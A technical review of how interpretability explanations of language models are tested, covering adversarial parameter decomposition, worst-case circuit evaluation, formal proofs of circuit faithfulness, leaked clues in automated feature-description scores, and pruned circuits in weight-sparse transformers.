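Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme example to answer the objection that *A* and *B* have no net effect, so leaving them out gives a shorter explanation. For each training text, someone could invent one component whose weights produce the model's output on that text, and call every other component unimportant there. This explanation reproduces every output, but it is a lookup table built without examining the model. It fails when an adversary switches the other texts' components back on, because they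 interfere.

The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If the components *S*₁ explain the output *f* on text *x*₁, and *S*₂ explain it on *x*₂, then

*f*(*x*₁ | *S*₁) ≈ *f*(*x*₁ | *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂) and *f*(*x*₂ | *S*₂) ≈ *f*(*x*₂ | *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂)

so the combined set works on both texts.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition applies this idea to a model's weights. It splits each weight matrix *W* into simple pieces and a remainder:

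*W* = Σ *U*ᵢ*V*ᵢᵀ + Δ

Each piece is a rank-one matrix with one input direction *V* and one output direction *U*. For an incoming activation *h*, it outputs (*V* · *h*)*U*, which is zero if *h* has no component along *V*. There can be more pieces than the full matrix has rows or columns, because a network may have more mechanisms than dimensions. Δ is the part of the full matrix that the pieces leave out.

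A second network, trained alongside the pieces, gives each piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at every position in a text. The method then multiplies the piece by a mask

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, and a piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength. If *g* is 0.6, the mask lies between 0.6 and 1. Δ always has an importance of 0, so the explanation can't rely on it.

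The methods differ in how they choose *r*. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), draw it at random. The 2026 method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), adds masks that an adversary chooses. It minimizes

β₁ × adversarial loss + β₂ × random loss + β₃ × importance + β₄ × frequency + β₅ × size of Δ

The first two terms measure the KL divergence between the original model's output and the masked model's. The importance term sums *gᵖ* over all pieces, because otherwise the second network could assign high importance to everything. The frequency term discourages pieces that do several unrelated jobs. If every importance is 0 or 1, a piece that matters at *s* positions adds *s* log₂(1 + *s*) to the loss. A piece with two jobs, each at 50 positions, adds 100 × log₂ 101, or about 666, while two separate pieces add about 567 in total. The last term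 keeps Δ small.

### Random and adversarial masks

Random masks can miss serious failures because their effects tend to average out. Suppose 100 pieces count as unimportant in an explanation. Half of them add 0.1 each to the logit difference, and the other half subtract 0.1 each. With random masks, their total effect has a standard deviation of only 0.29, but an adversary that removes all the negative pieces and keeps the positive ones shifts the logit difference by 5.

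VPD's adversary finds such masks by gradient ascent. It adjusts the values of *r* in the direction that increases the divergence, resets any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1, and repeats. Restarting for every batch of texts would take too much compute, so during training the adversary keeps its values from one batch to the next and updates them three times per batch. For evaluation, it restarts and takes more steps.

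### Recovery of known mechanisms

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested SPD on toy models. One squeezes five input features into two dimensions and then rebuilds them:

*x̂* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

The model needs a column of *W* only when the matching feature is present, so each column is a separate mechanism. Of the 20 pieces available to SPD, five each matched a column, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000, and the rest shrank to almost nothing. SPD did equally well with 40 features in ten dimensions. When the experimenters inserted a matrix that passes its input through unchanged, SPD also gave it the right number of pieces, while an earlier method failed on that version.

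Another toy model uses 50 neurons to approximate 100 functions, *yᵢ* = *xᵢ* + ReLU(*xᵢ*). SPD split the neurons' input matrix into 100 pieces, one per function, but treated their output matrix as a single mechanism. The earlier method had split both matrices into 100 pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think SPD is right about the output matrix, but they didn't know the correct answer beforehand, so this part of the test is weaker.

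The result also depended on the weight of the importance term. Several pieces responded to one function if the weight was too low, and SPD split the outgoing matrix too if it was too high. The original code allowed masks to go below 0, and the VPD team later found that this splitting largely disappears when they can't.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) tested adversarial masks on the same 100-function model. Its method decomposes only the mechanisms that process chosen inputs and leaves the rest in Δ. The adversary can ablate Δ on those inputs, which keeps the explanation from relying on it. When three of the 100 inputs were targeted, the method recovered exactly the three correct mechanisms in the incoming matrix and converged in about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for a full decomposition.

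None of these toy models has attention heads, though Bushnaq and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered induction heads from a toy transformer. None of the three papers reports a test on Tracr or InterpBench models, which would allow a comparison with ACDC or EAP.

### VPD on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, 205 of these (about 2%) had an importance above 0 at any one position.

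The table gives the model's loss at predicting the next token when the pieces replace its weights, without Δ. The last column gives the percentage of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
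| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The pieces VPD labels important reproduce most of the model's behaviour, but keeping only those pieces raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which cancels the benefit of nearly nine-tenths of the training. Random masks give a lower loss because they also leave the supposedly unimportant pieces partly on.

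The adversary does far more damage, and the damage depends on how long it searches.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

At a divergence of 40, the masked model gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model. The adversary can only weaken pieces with an importance below 1, so VPD clearly fails its own definition of mechanistic faithfulness if we take the definition literally.

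### How strict the adversary should be

Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness. A network in superposition contains many circuits that are idle on a given input but still add a little noise. Their contributions normally cancel, as they do for the 100 pieces above. An unrestricted adversary can remove the negative contributions and leave the positive ones, which add up to a large error. To pass such a test, we would have to count all 100 pieces as important, even though each contributes almost nothing.

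During evaluation, they therefore require the adversary to use the same *r* for a given piece on every text in a batch of 128. Masks tuned to the noise in one text should then have little effect on the rest of the batch, but the adversary should still be able to exploit systematic flaws that affect many texts. This is also closer to how people would use the pieces. Someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the same pieces for every text, and would want the model's behavior on other subjects to stay the same.

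The divergence reached 40 with the restriction already in place, so noise in a single text can't explain that result. But the adversary had tens of thousands of masks to adjust, so it may still have overfitted to those 128 texts. Applying the same masks to new texts would show whether it had.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations that people are likely to make in practice. This standard is sensible for editing a model, but it doesn't give a search a definite threshold.

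### Tests outside the objective

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate a model's MLP layers. A transcoder can receive either the model's original activations or activations that earlier transcoders have already altered. Some transcoders trained on original activations raised the model's loss by only 0.18 when tested on them. When tested on altered activations, transcoders trained this way raised it by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's pieces for the same layers raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in both of these tests and in a third that replaced one layer at a time. The best transcoders beat VPD on the test they had trained for but did far worse on the other, which supports the case against optimizing for one fixed test.

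Vigouroux and Sharkey found a similar contrast in a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Ordinary decomposition on these two prompts reproduced the right outputs, but removing any of its pieces disrupted unrelated text. Their own method, which also trains on other text, found pieces whose removal erased the two completions and had almost no effect elsewhere.

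They then swapped the output directions of the "np" and "pd" pieces. The model wrote "import numpy as pd" and "import pandas as np", and most of its other predictions barely changed. They tried only two pairs of pieces, and they describe memorized phrases like these as an easy case. But the objective doesn't reward pieces for being rewirable, so it is hard to explain the result as gaming the objective.

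In a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team writes that adversarial ablation seemed important for finding the pieces that matter to an output. They think this casts doubt on the circuits that most other methods find. Those methods don't test whether their circuits fail under adversarial ablation, but the team has not compared them with VPD on known circuits.

### What a search could still exploit

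An adversary doesn't solve the problem of duplicate mechanisms, such as the two identical paths in Wang and colleagues' example. If the explanation marks one path as important, the adversary can't ablate it, so the output survives even when the other path is ablated. The search then scores better on the importance term by leaving the other path out, and it returns only half of the mechanism. Vigouroux and Sharkey list this as an open problem. The underlying reason, according to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), is that components interact, so an ablation doesn't measure the true causal role of any one of them.

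The search could also find explanations that this adversary can't break. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the adversary might get stuck on a poor set of masks during training, which would make the adversarial loss useless. Restarting the adversary for evaluation guards against this, but it can still miss damaging masks that take more steps to find than it is given.

The network that assigns the importances reads the model's activations at every layer and position, so it could also work out the model's answer and choose pieces that produce it. By its published dimensions, it has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately leave the test that keeps only the important pieces out of the objective. They say including it would make near-perfect reconstruction trivial without capturing more of the model's computation.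 The adversary makes such reconstruction harder by switching other pieces back on.

### Searching for the worst input

VPD's adversary chooses the masks but not the texts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked instead for the inputs on which a published circuit fails. For each of three circuits, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 altered prompts, which supplied the replacement signals, and measured the KL divergence for all million pairs.

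| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The greater-than circuit was the most robust, and its top prediction matched the model's even on its ten worst pairs. The indirect object circuit failed on ordinary sentences. In its worst case, the sentence describes Tiffany and Sean going to the house and Sean giving a basketball to someone. The model predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit predicts "them".

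uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, since six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace. The other four involve a basketball, so this can't be the whole explanation. The altered prompts probably matter too. In the worst case, the altered prompt has Daniel giving a drink after Samuel and Adam went to the garden, which "them" would complete naturally. "Them" was the circuit's top answer in eight of the ten pairs. Some of the divergence may therefore be what Li and Janson call spoofing, where the replacement signals insert a wrong answer.

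The pairing was also harsher than in the original studies, which kept the object and place the same in both prompts. With that restriction, the indirect object circuit did better on average, but its worst case was still 15 standard deviations above the mean.

A random sample can bound a percentile, but it can't establish the true maximum. With 1,049 independent pairs, the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. The remaining 1% of inputs could still be much worse. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso propose using such measures as search objectives, but they did not test the proposal.

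### Bounds and proofs

Searching for failures overrepresents them in the sample, which makes it harder to estimate how often they occur. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) corrects for this by weighting. If the search draws an ablation twice as often as the chosen distribution would, each result from that ablation counts half. The resulting confidence interval remains valid even if the experimenter keeps checking it and stops early. But it bounds only the average, so a circuit with an average score of 99% could still fail completely on 1% of cases.

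Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove bounds on the worst case. They join the model and the circuit into one network and use a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output. For a given input *x*, it checks that

‖circuit(*x*, α) − model(*x*)‖ ≤ δ

for every set of replacement values α that the model could produce over a continuous range of inputs. This is adversarial ablation with a proof in place of a search. The table compares circuits found this way with circuits found by zero and mean ablation, on small image classifiers.

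| Dataset | Zero ablation: circuits that pass | Mean ablation: circuits that pass | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.4% | 33.3% | 90 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 58.0% | 55.7% | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 38.0% | 40.5% | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 57.1% | 63.3% | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits all pass by construction. They are about the same size as the others, so the extra robustness didn't come from keeping many more components. The ordinary searches took less than a second.

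A proof can also keep a search that deletes components one at a time from getting stuck with a useless pair that it could only remove together. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the guarantee covers a range of inputs as well as replacement values, the replacement values come from at least as wide a range, and they can occur in any combination. Under these conditions, adding components never breaks a valid circuit, so the search ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed.

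Current verifiers can't handle large language models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) works at the scale of GPT-2 by replacing one mechanism with a short program and adjusting the model around it. A solver then proves that a three-connection circuit for handling quotation marks matches the program on 1,280 prompts. But the proof applies to the altered model, so the original GPT-2 may compute its answers differently.

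*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a circuit is stable and leaves out components whose inclusion is unstable. The resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate than the baselines and had up to 80% fewer components. Stability rules out components that appear by chance, but a search that makes the same mistake every time would also return a stable circuit.

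## Can a wrong description earn a high activation score?

Defenders of activation scores argue that a description can't predict a feature's activity on new text unless it captures something true about the feature. One early worry was that testing a description on the passages that activate the feature most would inflate the score. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) recomputed its scores using only random passages and concluded that the choice of passages did not explain the high scores.

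Critics reply that a high score can have other causes. The software that builds the test may leave clues in it, the examples may happen to favour one description, or the text may contain patterns that appear in any network's activations, even an untrained one's.

### Test items that reveal the answer

Neuronpedia stores the results of fuzzing tests, in which a language model judges whether marked tokens fit a description. A typical test for a GPT-2 small feature has 25 short passages: 20 that activate the feature and five that don't.

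In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen found that the number of marked tokens in a test passage can reveal whether the passage is active. In an active passage, the test-building software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's peak. An inactive passage has no activations, so the software marks as many tokens as are active in the average active passage, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens below the 30% threshold, so inactive passages tend to have more marks, averaging 3.6 against 1.9 in active passages.

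Suppose a feature's activation in every active passage is 10 on one token, 2 on the next and 0 elsewhere. Only the first token reaches the threshold, so each active passage gets one mark. But each active passage has two active tokens, so *n* is 2 and each inactive passage gets two marks. One stored test, for feature 24047, has this pattern of marks. Counting the marks in that test gives the right answer for all 25 passages, regardless of the description.

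Chen applied the rule "active unless the passage has *n* marks" to 1,001 stored tests of 500 random features. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969, against 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. (Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them with a version of the original software, which also reproduced the order of the passages in every test.)

This rule has an unfair advantage because it uses *n*, which comes from activations unavailable to a scorer. The table also includes two rules that don't need *n*.

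| Method | GPT-2 small, first 500 features | GPT-2 small, 500 new features | Gemma-2 2B, 12 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models with the description | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Active unless the passage has *n* marks | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Active if it has fewer marks than the test's maximum | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| Active if its marks form one unbroken run | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |

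Chen devised the last two rules, and another rule that scored only 0.173, after seeing the first result, so the new features are the fairer test. Both rules still beat the language models on those features. On Gemma, one scored higher than the language models and the other lower, and 12 features are too few to draw a conclusion.

The marks' positions also help distinguish active passages from inactive ones. Neuronpedia cuts each GPT-2 passage to 17 tokens around the peak, so 91% of active passages peak on the ninth token. The rule "active if the ninth token is marked" scores 0.979. Part of this score comes from a fixed random seed, which puts the marks in inactive passages at the same few positions every time. With random positions, the rule would score 0.880. EleutherAI's current scoring software has a similar flaw. It always marks one particular token in an inactive passage, and a rule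 that checks only that token scores 0.978.

Simulation doesn't mark tokens in the passages, but centring the passages can still raise a wrong description's score. Predicting an activation of 1 on the ninth token and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations on Neuronpedia's passages. Detection also shows the passages unmarked, so it avoids cues from marks.

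### Whether the scorers used the clues

A test can contain a clue that no scorer uses. To find out, Chen removed the clue and scored the same descriptions again. The method follows from a limit on what the marks can reveal:

best balanced accuracy from marks alone = ½ (1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of marks on active and inactive passages, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If 90% of active passages have one mark and all other passages have two, TV is 0.9 and the best possible score is 0.95. If inactive passages get their marks from the same distribution as active ones, no rule based on marks can beat 0.5 on average.

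Chen gave each inactive passage the marks of an active one. The counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two main language models in the stored tests, changed by only 0.001. Llama was evidently not using the marks.

The other main scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is no longer available, so Chen could only study its old answers. It accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the central token was unmarked, which suggests that it used the marks' position. Those passages may also have been harder, but Llama's acceptance rate on them fell by only about 4 points. Neither model showed signs of counting marks.

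Descriptions also matter when the passages contain no such clues. Chen cut 64-token windows from web text, with the peak activation at a random position, and simulated 49 features using Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, which belong to other features. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. These gaps are good evidence that the descriptions contain information about their features, though a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activations.

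Chen proposes that researchers report every score beside the best rule that ignores the description. If *f* is the scorer, *e* the description, *ẽ* a shuffled description and *S* the best such rule's score on the same items, then a score is evidence about *e* only when

score(*f*; *e*) > *S* and score(*f*; *ẽ*) ≤ *S*

The stored fuzzing scores fail the first condition, since 0.838 is below 0.969. Jev's score on the web text passes it easily, because always guessing the centre of the window scores 0.003. The shuffled score of 0.013 is slightly above 0.003, so the second condition needs to allow for some noise.

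The rule can reject good evidence. Llama's fuzzing score fails the rule on the original items, although removing the clue showed that Llama had reached that score without counting marks. The rule can also accept a bad description, because a shuffled description is usually about something else and is easy to beat. For example, the description "the word stop" would pass the rule even if the feature responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

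Chen found no evidence that the clues have led researchers to rank features wrongly. Jev's ranking of the 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages correlated at 0.732 with its ranking on the web text and at 0.512 with the centre rule's ranking. Its scores averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the web text, but a further experiment indicated that the difference came from the shorter passages, not the centring.

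That reassurance is limited because the ranking test may be insensitive. When Chen planted a position clue in half of the features, the test detected no harm in any of 200 trials. But the clue raised scores and hardly changed their order, so the trials couldn't show whether the test would detect a real reordering.

### How much the settings matter

A description can also score well because of the examples that happen to be in its test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured this on about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It changed one setting at a time and calculated how consistent each feature's score was, using the intraclass correlation:

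ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means that a feature gets the same score every time, and an ICC of 0 means that two scores for the same feature are no more alike than scores for two different features. Each cell gives the figure for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
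| Random draw of active examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Source of the text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording a description hardly affects its simulation score, but drawing new examples changes the scores so much that they are almost useless for telling which features are easier to describe. The ten features with the best simulation or detection scores on one draw of examples overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing scores were inconsistent even when only the wording changed.

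The settings together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the sparse autoencoder. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% and the design for less than 7%. For detection on Apertus, the source of the text accounted for 50% and the design for 11%. Some of the effect of the text may be legitimate, since a feature for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia. But that explanation doesn't cover the inconsistency in scores between two general collections of web text.

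The paper concludes that comparisons between published autoencoders may reflect differences in settings. That conclusion is more convincing for the source of the text than for the random draw of examples, because luck in the draw mostly averages out over hundreds of features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* scored one autoencoder five times with different random seeds, and its average detection-style score varied so little that a difference of 0.016 between two autoencoders would be reliable. Changing the source of the text, however, shifts the scores of many features together. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the average simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the source.

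A search that chooses a description for one feature can't average over hundreds of features, so its choice depends more on which passages happen to be sampled. Chen tried choosing among the two or more descriptions that Neuronpedia lists for each of the 49 features. When Chen split a feature's passages in half, the best description differed between the halves 25% to 31% of the time. It differed about as often between Neuronpedia's passages and the web text, so ten passages per feature were too few to tell whether the clues had changed the choice.

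These consistency figures don't measure whether the scores are correct. As Chen points out, a clue present under every setting adds no variation, so a score can be perfectly consistent and still come from counting marks.

### Random networks and random directions

Another way to test a score is to apply it to networks that have learned nothing, since their features can't reflect learned computation. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores of the random and trained networks overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, which fits a 2023 finding by Anthropic researchers that such scores did separate trained from random one-layer networks.

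Fuzzing scores did fall almost to chance in a control where Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for each token, so that the same word got a different vector every time it appeared. They used EleutherAI's scoring software, so this is some evidence that its scorer wasn't just counting marks, since counting would have worked on the control too.

A random network still turns each word of real text into a consistent pattern of activity, which a sparse autoencoder can pick out as a feature for that word. A commenter made this point in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the paper, and noted that all three random-network features shown in the appendix responded to a single token, which is the easiest kind of feature to describe. The commenter also quoted Anthropic's experiment, in which the random network had features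 for tokens such as "span" and "file", while its other features made little sense.

Heap and colleagues' own data support this explanation. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*)

where *p*(*t*) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. A feature that responds only to "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way.

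The result shows that a high average score can't establish that a model learned anything, because a correct description of a trivial feature scores as well as a correct description of an interesting one. "The word file" is a correct description of a feature that responds to "file", even in a random network, so the result doesn't show that wrong descriptions score well. Heap and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders may still capture more from trained networks than from random ones.

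*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the trained model, Gemma-2 2B, and made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, each feature's decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Features from this version had an average detection score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. These averages come from a single run on 200 features from each autoencoder.

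This is less damaging than it looks because the constraint is fairly loose. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given target, so a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to the target (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. By the paper's calculation, these autoencoders have practically no chance of matching a true feature exactly, but they can respond to a feature without an exact match.

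The experimenters also let the encoder learn. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the detection score measures only that. A better control for this score is the version with a random, fixed encoder, where only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. So the detection score falls when the pattern of activity is random, although some random patterns still match a description fairly well. The paper presents its results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

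### A weak test or a gamed one

These studies show that something other than a good description can pass the tests. What a search can change determines which of these weaknesses it could exploit.

A search that only writes descriptions can't alter the marks, but it could point the scorer to them. For feature 24047, the description "exactly one marked token" would identify every active passage without describing the feature. Nobody has reported a search producing such a description. However, fuzzing scores vary so much with wording that a search could raise them just by trying many paraphrases and keeping the one that happened to score highest.

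A search that also trains its scorer can raise scores more directly, because the scorer can learn to predict activations without the description. Chen trained a small network to predict activations on Neuronpedia's passages. With the descriptions, it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. An identical network trained without them reached 0.438, or 83% as much. That network had presumably learned from both the position of the peak and the text, though it did worse than the centre rule, which scored 0.716 on the same passages. The network trained with descriptions fell to 0.193 on the web text. This is the clearest case of optimization raising the score without relying on the description, but Chen optimized the scorer and not the explanation.

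If a search can choose the features or train the autoencoder, it could favour features that respond to one token, since these are easy to describe. If it can redraw the test examples, it could keep the draw that gives the highest score. None of these studies found a search doing either.

The search that He and colleagues trained could not raise its reward by counting marks, because that reward came from the model's real activations on newly written text. Its descriptions still got worse at predicting a feature's effect on the output as the number of candidates grew. This is better evidence that optimizing an activation score can do harm than anything yet found with the clues in test items.

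### An experiment that would settle the dispute

None of these studies could check whether a description was right, because nobody knows the right descriptions of features in ordinary models. An experimenter could avoid this problem by writing short programs that assign activations to real text, much like the planted functions in *FIND*. For example, one program might assign an activation to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

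The experimenter would build two fuzzing tests for each program, one with the usual marks and one with matched marks. The same search would then run on each test with 10, 100 and 1,000 candidate descriptions. The experimenter would compare each winning description's predictions with the program's output on fresh, unmarked text with peaks at random positions.

If adding candidates raised the score on the usual test but not accuracy on fresh text, and raised both on the matched test, the search would be exploiting the marks. If accuracy rose equally on both tests, the defenders would be right that this clue does no harm in practice. If the score rose faster than accuracy on both tests, the cause would be something other than the marks, such as a lucky choice of examples.

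The candidates should include near misses such as "the word stop". A score that rejects shuffled descriptions but prefers a near miss to the correct description would still lead a search to the wrong one.

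## Does optimizing faithfulness find the mechanism the model uses?

If a search finds a small circuit with high faithfulness, those components can produce the behaviour while everything else is ablated. Researchers usually infer from this that the intact model produces the behaviour in the same way. Defenders of this inference argue that a few components out of thousands are unlikely to reproduce a behaviour by accident, so a small circuit that works is probably part of the real mechanism.

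Critics reply that a search compares a huge number of subsets of components and keeps whichever scores best, so a high score may show only that pruning can build a high-scoring circuit from the parts of a large network. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two circuits for indirect object identification that both get every answer right but share only 4.1% of their combined parts. The model may contain two mechanisms, but the circuits' accuracy doesn't establish that it uses either.

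### Small circuits in weight-sparse transformers

The defenders' best evidence comes from models that researchers trained to be easy to prune. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. In the sparsest models, about 999 in every 1,000 weights are zero. The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark.

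For each task, their search learns a mask for every component, much as edge pruning does for connections, and uses mean ablation with averages from the training text. The components are very small: single neurons, single channels within an attention head, and single reads from or writes to the model's running total. The search minimizes

task loss + λ × number of components kept

The task loss is the average of −log *p*(correct token). Gao and colleagues look for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token. This objective rewards a circuit for giving the correct answer, whereas faithfulness rewards it for matching the model's answer. The two objectives are nearly the same on tasks that the model almost always gets right.

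At the same loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar ability. The circuit for closing strings has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

The circuit for closing lists also predicted mistakes by the unpruned model. One head in the circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold to select "]" or "]]".

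| Text so far | Open brackets / tokens | Average | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 / 10 | 0.10 | "]", correct |
| Nested list | 2 / 10 | 0.20 | "]]", correct |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 / 12 | 0.17 | "]]", wrong |
| Long nested list | 2 / 40 | 0.05 | "]", wrong |

Both tricks worked when Gao and colleagues tried them on real prompts. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. If pruning had merely assembled the circuit from unrelated parts, we would not expect the circuit to predict the intact model's errors.

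This evidence covers a few favourable cases. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits in detail, choosing them because they looked simple. They edited the bracket circuit by hand, including rescaling two of its signals. They showed that ablating the circuits severely impairs the model, but a circuit needs only one indispensable component to pass that test.

They chose mean ablation partly because activation patching gave better scores but worse circuits. For example, in a task about whether a variable holds a set or a string, both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the step that copies the name.

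Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test that requires, among other things, that a circuit keep working when each component outside it is set to any value it takes on ordinary text. They defend mean ablation by arguing that pushing a model into unusual activity should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is probably true of randomly chosen circuits, but a search that optimizes faithfulness selects the circuits for which the unusual activity helps.

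### What pruning can build

A later replication trained similar sparse models on simple stories and pruned them to find circuits for three tasks. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary model on two of the tasks, but only two of the sparse models did on the third. The circuits looked interpretable too, but further tests gave reasons to doubt that the unpruned models work the same way as the circuits.

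One of the tasks was to continue a sentence such as "when Leo went home," with "he" or "she". The replication's author replaced it with a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 components with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability above 95% for the correct nonsense word. The ordinary task needed about 10 components for a similar loss.

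The nonsense circuit can't be how the model does the task, because the model doesn't do the task. The circuit was probably easier to find by pruning because the model already represents whether a name is male or female, so the search only had to connect that information to two common words.

This result is direct evidence against optimizing task loss but only indirect evidence against optimizing faithfulness, because a search that compared the circuit's output with the full model's would have rejected the nonsense circuit. Still, if 30 components can produce a behaviour the model lacks, finding 30 that reproduce a behaviour it has is only weak evidence of how the model produces it. The real circuit's smaller size is some evidence in its favour, and researchers can use a nonsense task to judge how small a circuit must be for its size to count as evidence.

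Some components also functioned differently before and after pruning. In a simplified version of indirect object identification, one component was active on male names in the original model but had negative activity on female names in the pruned model. Another component, at the end of the sentence, indicated the gender of the first name in the pruned model but not in the original.

In a circuit for the "he" or "she" task, pruning had removed the components that direct one head's attention to the name, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still gave the right answers because the remaining components were active almost only on names, which left the head little else to copy. But the circuit omitted a step that the original model uses.

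### Circuits that fail on new prompts

The simplified indirect object task uses sentences such as "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged", which should continue with "her". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a rule that matches the first person's gender and a rule that picks the opposite of the second person's both give the right answer every time.

| Prompt | First person's gender | Opposite of second person's |
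|---|---|---|
| "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged" | her | her |
| "when Mia was at the store, Rita urged" | her | him |

On prompts with two people of the same gender, the larger model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% (counting only "him" and "her"), so it couldn't have been relying on the second rule. The replication's author pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, as the second rule would.

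Measuring faithfulness on the original prompts would not have distinguished the two rules, because both match the model's answers on those prompts. Adding same-gender prompts would distinguish them, but an experimenter has to think of the alternative rule before adding prompts that exclude it.

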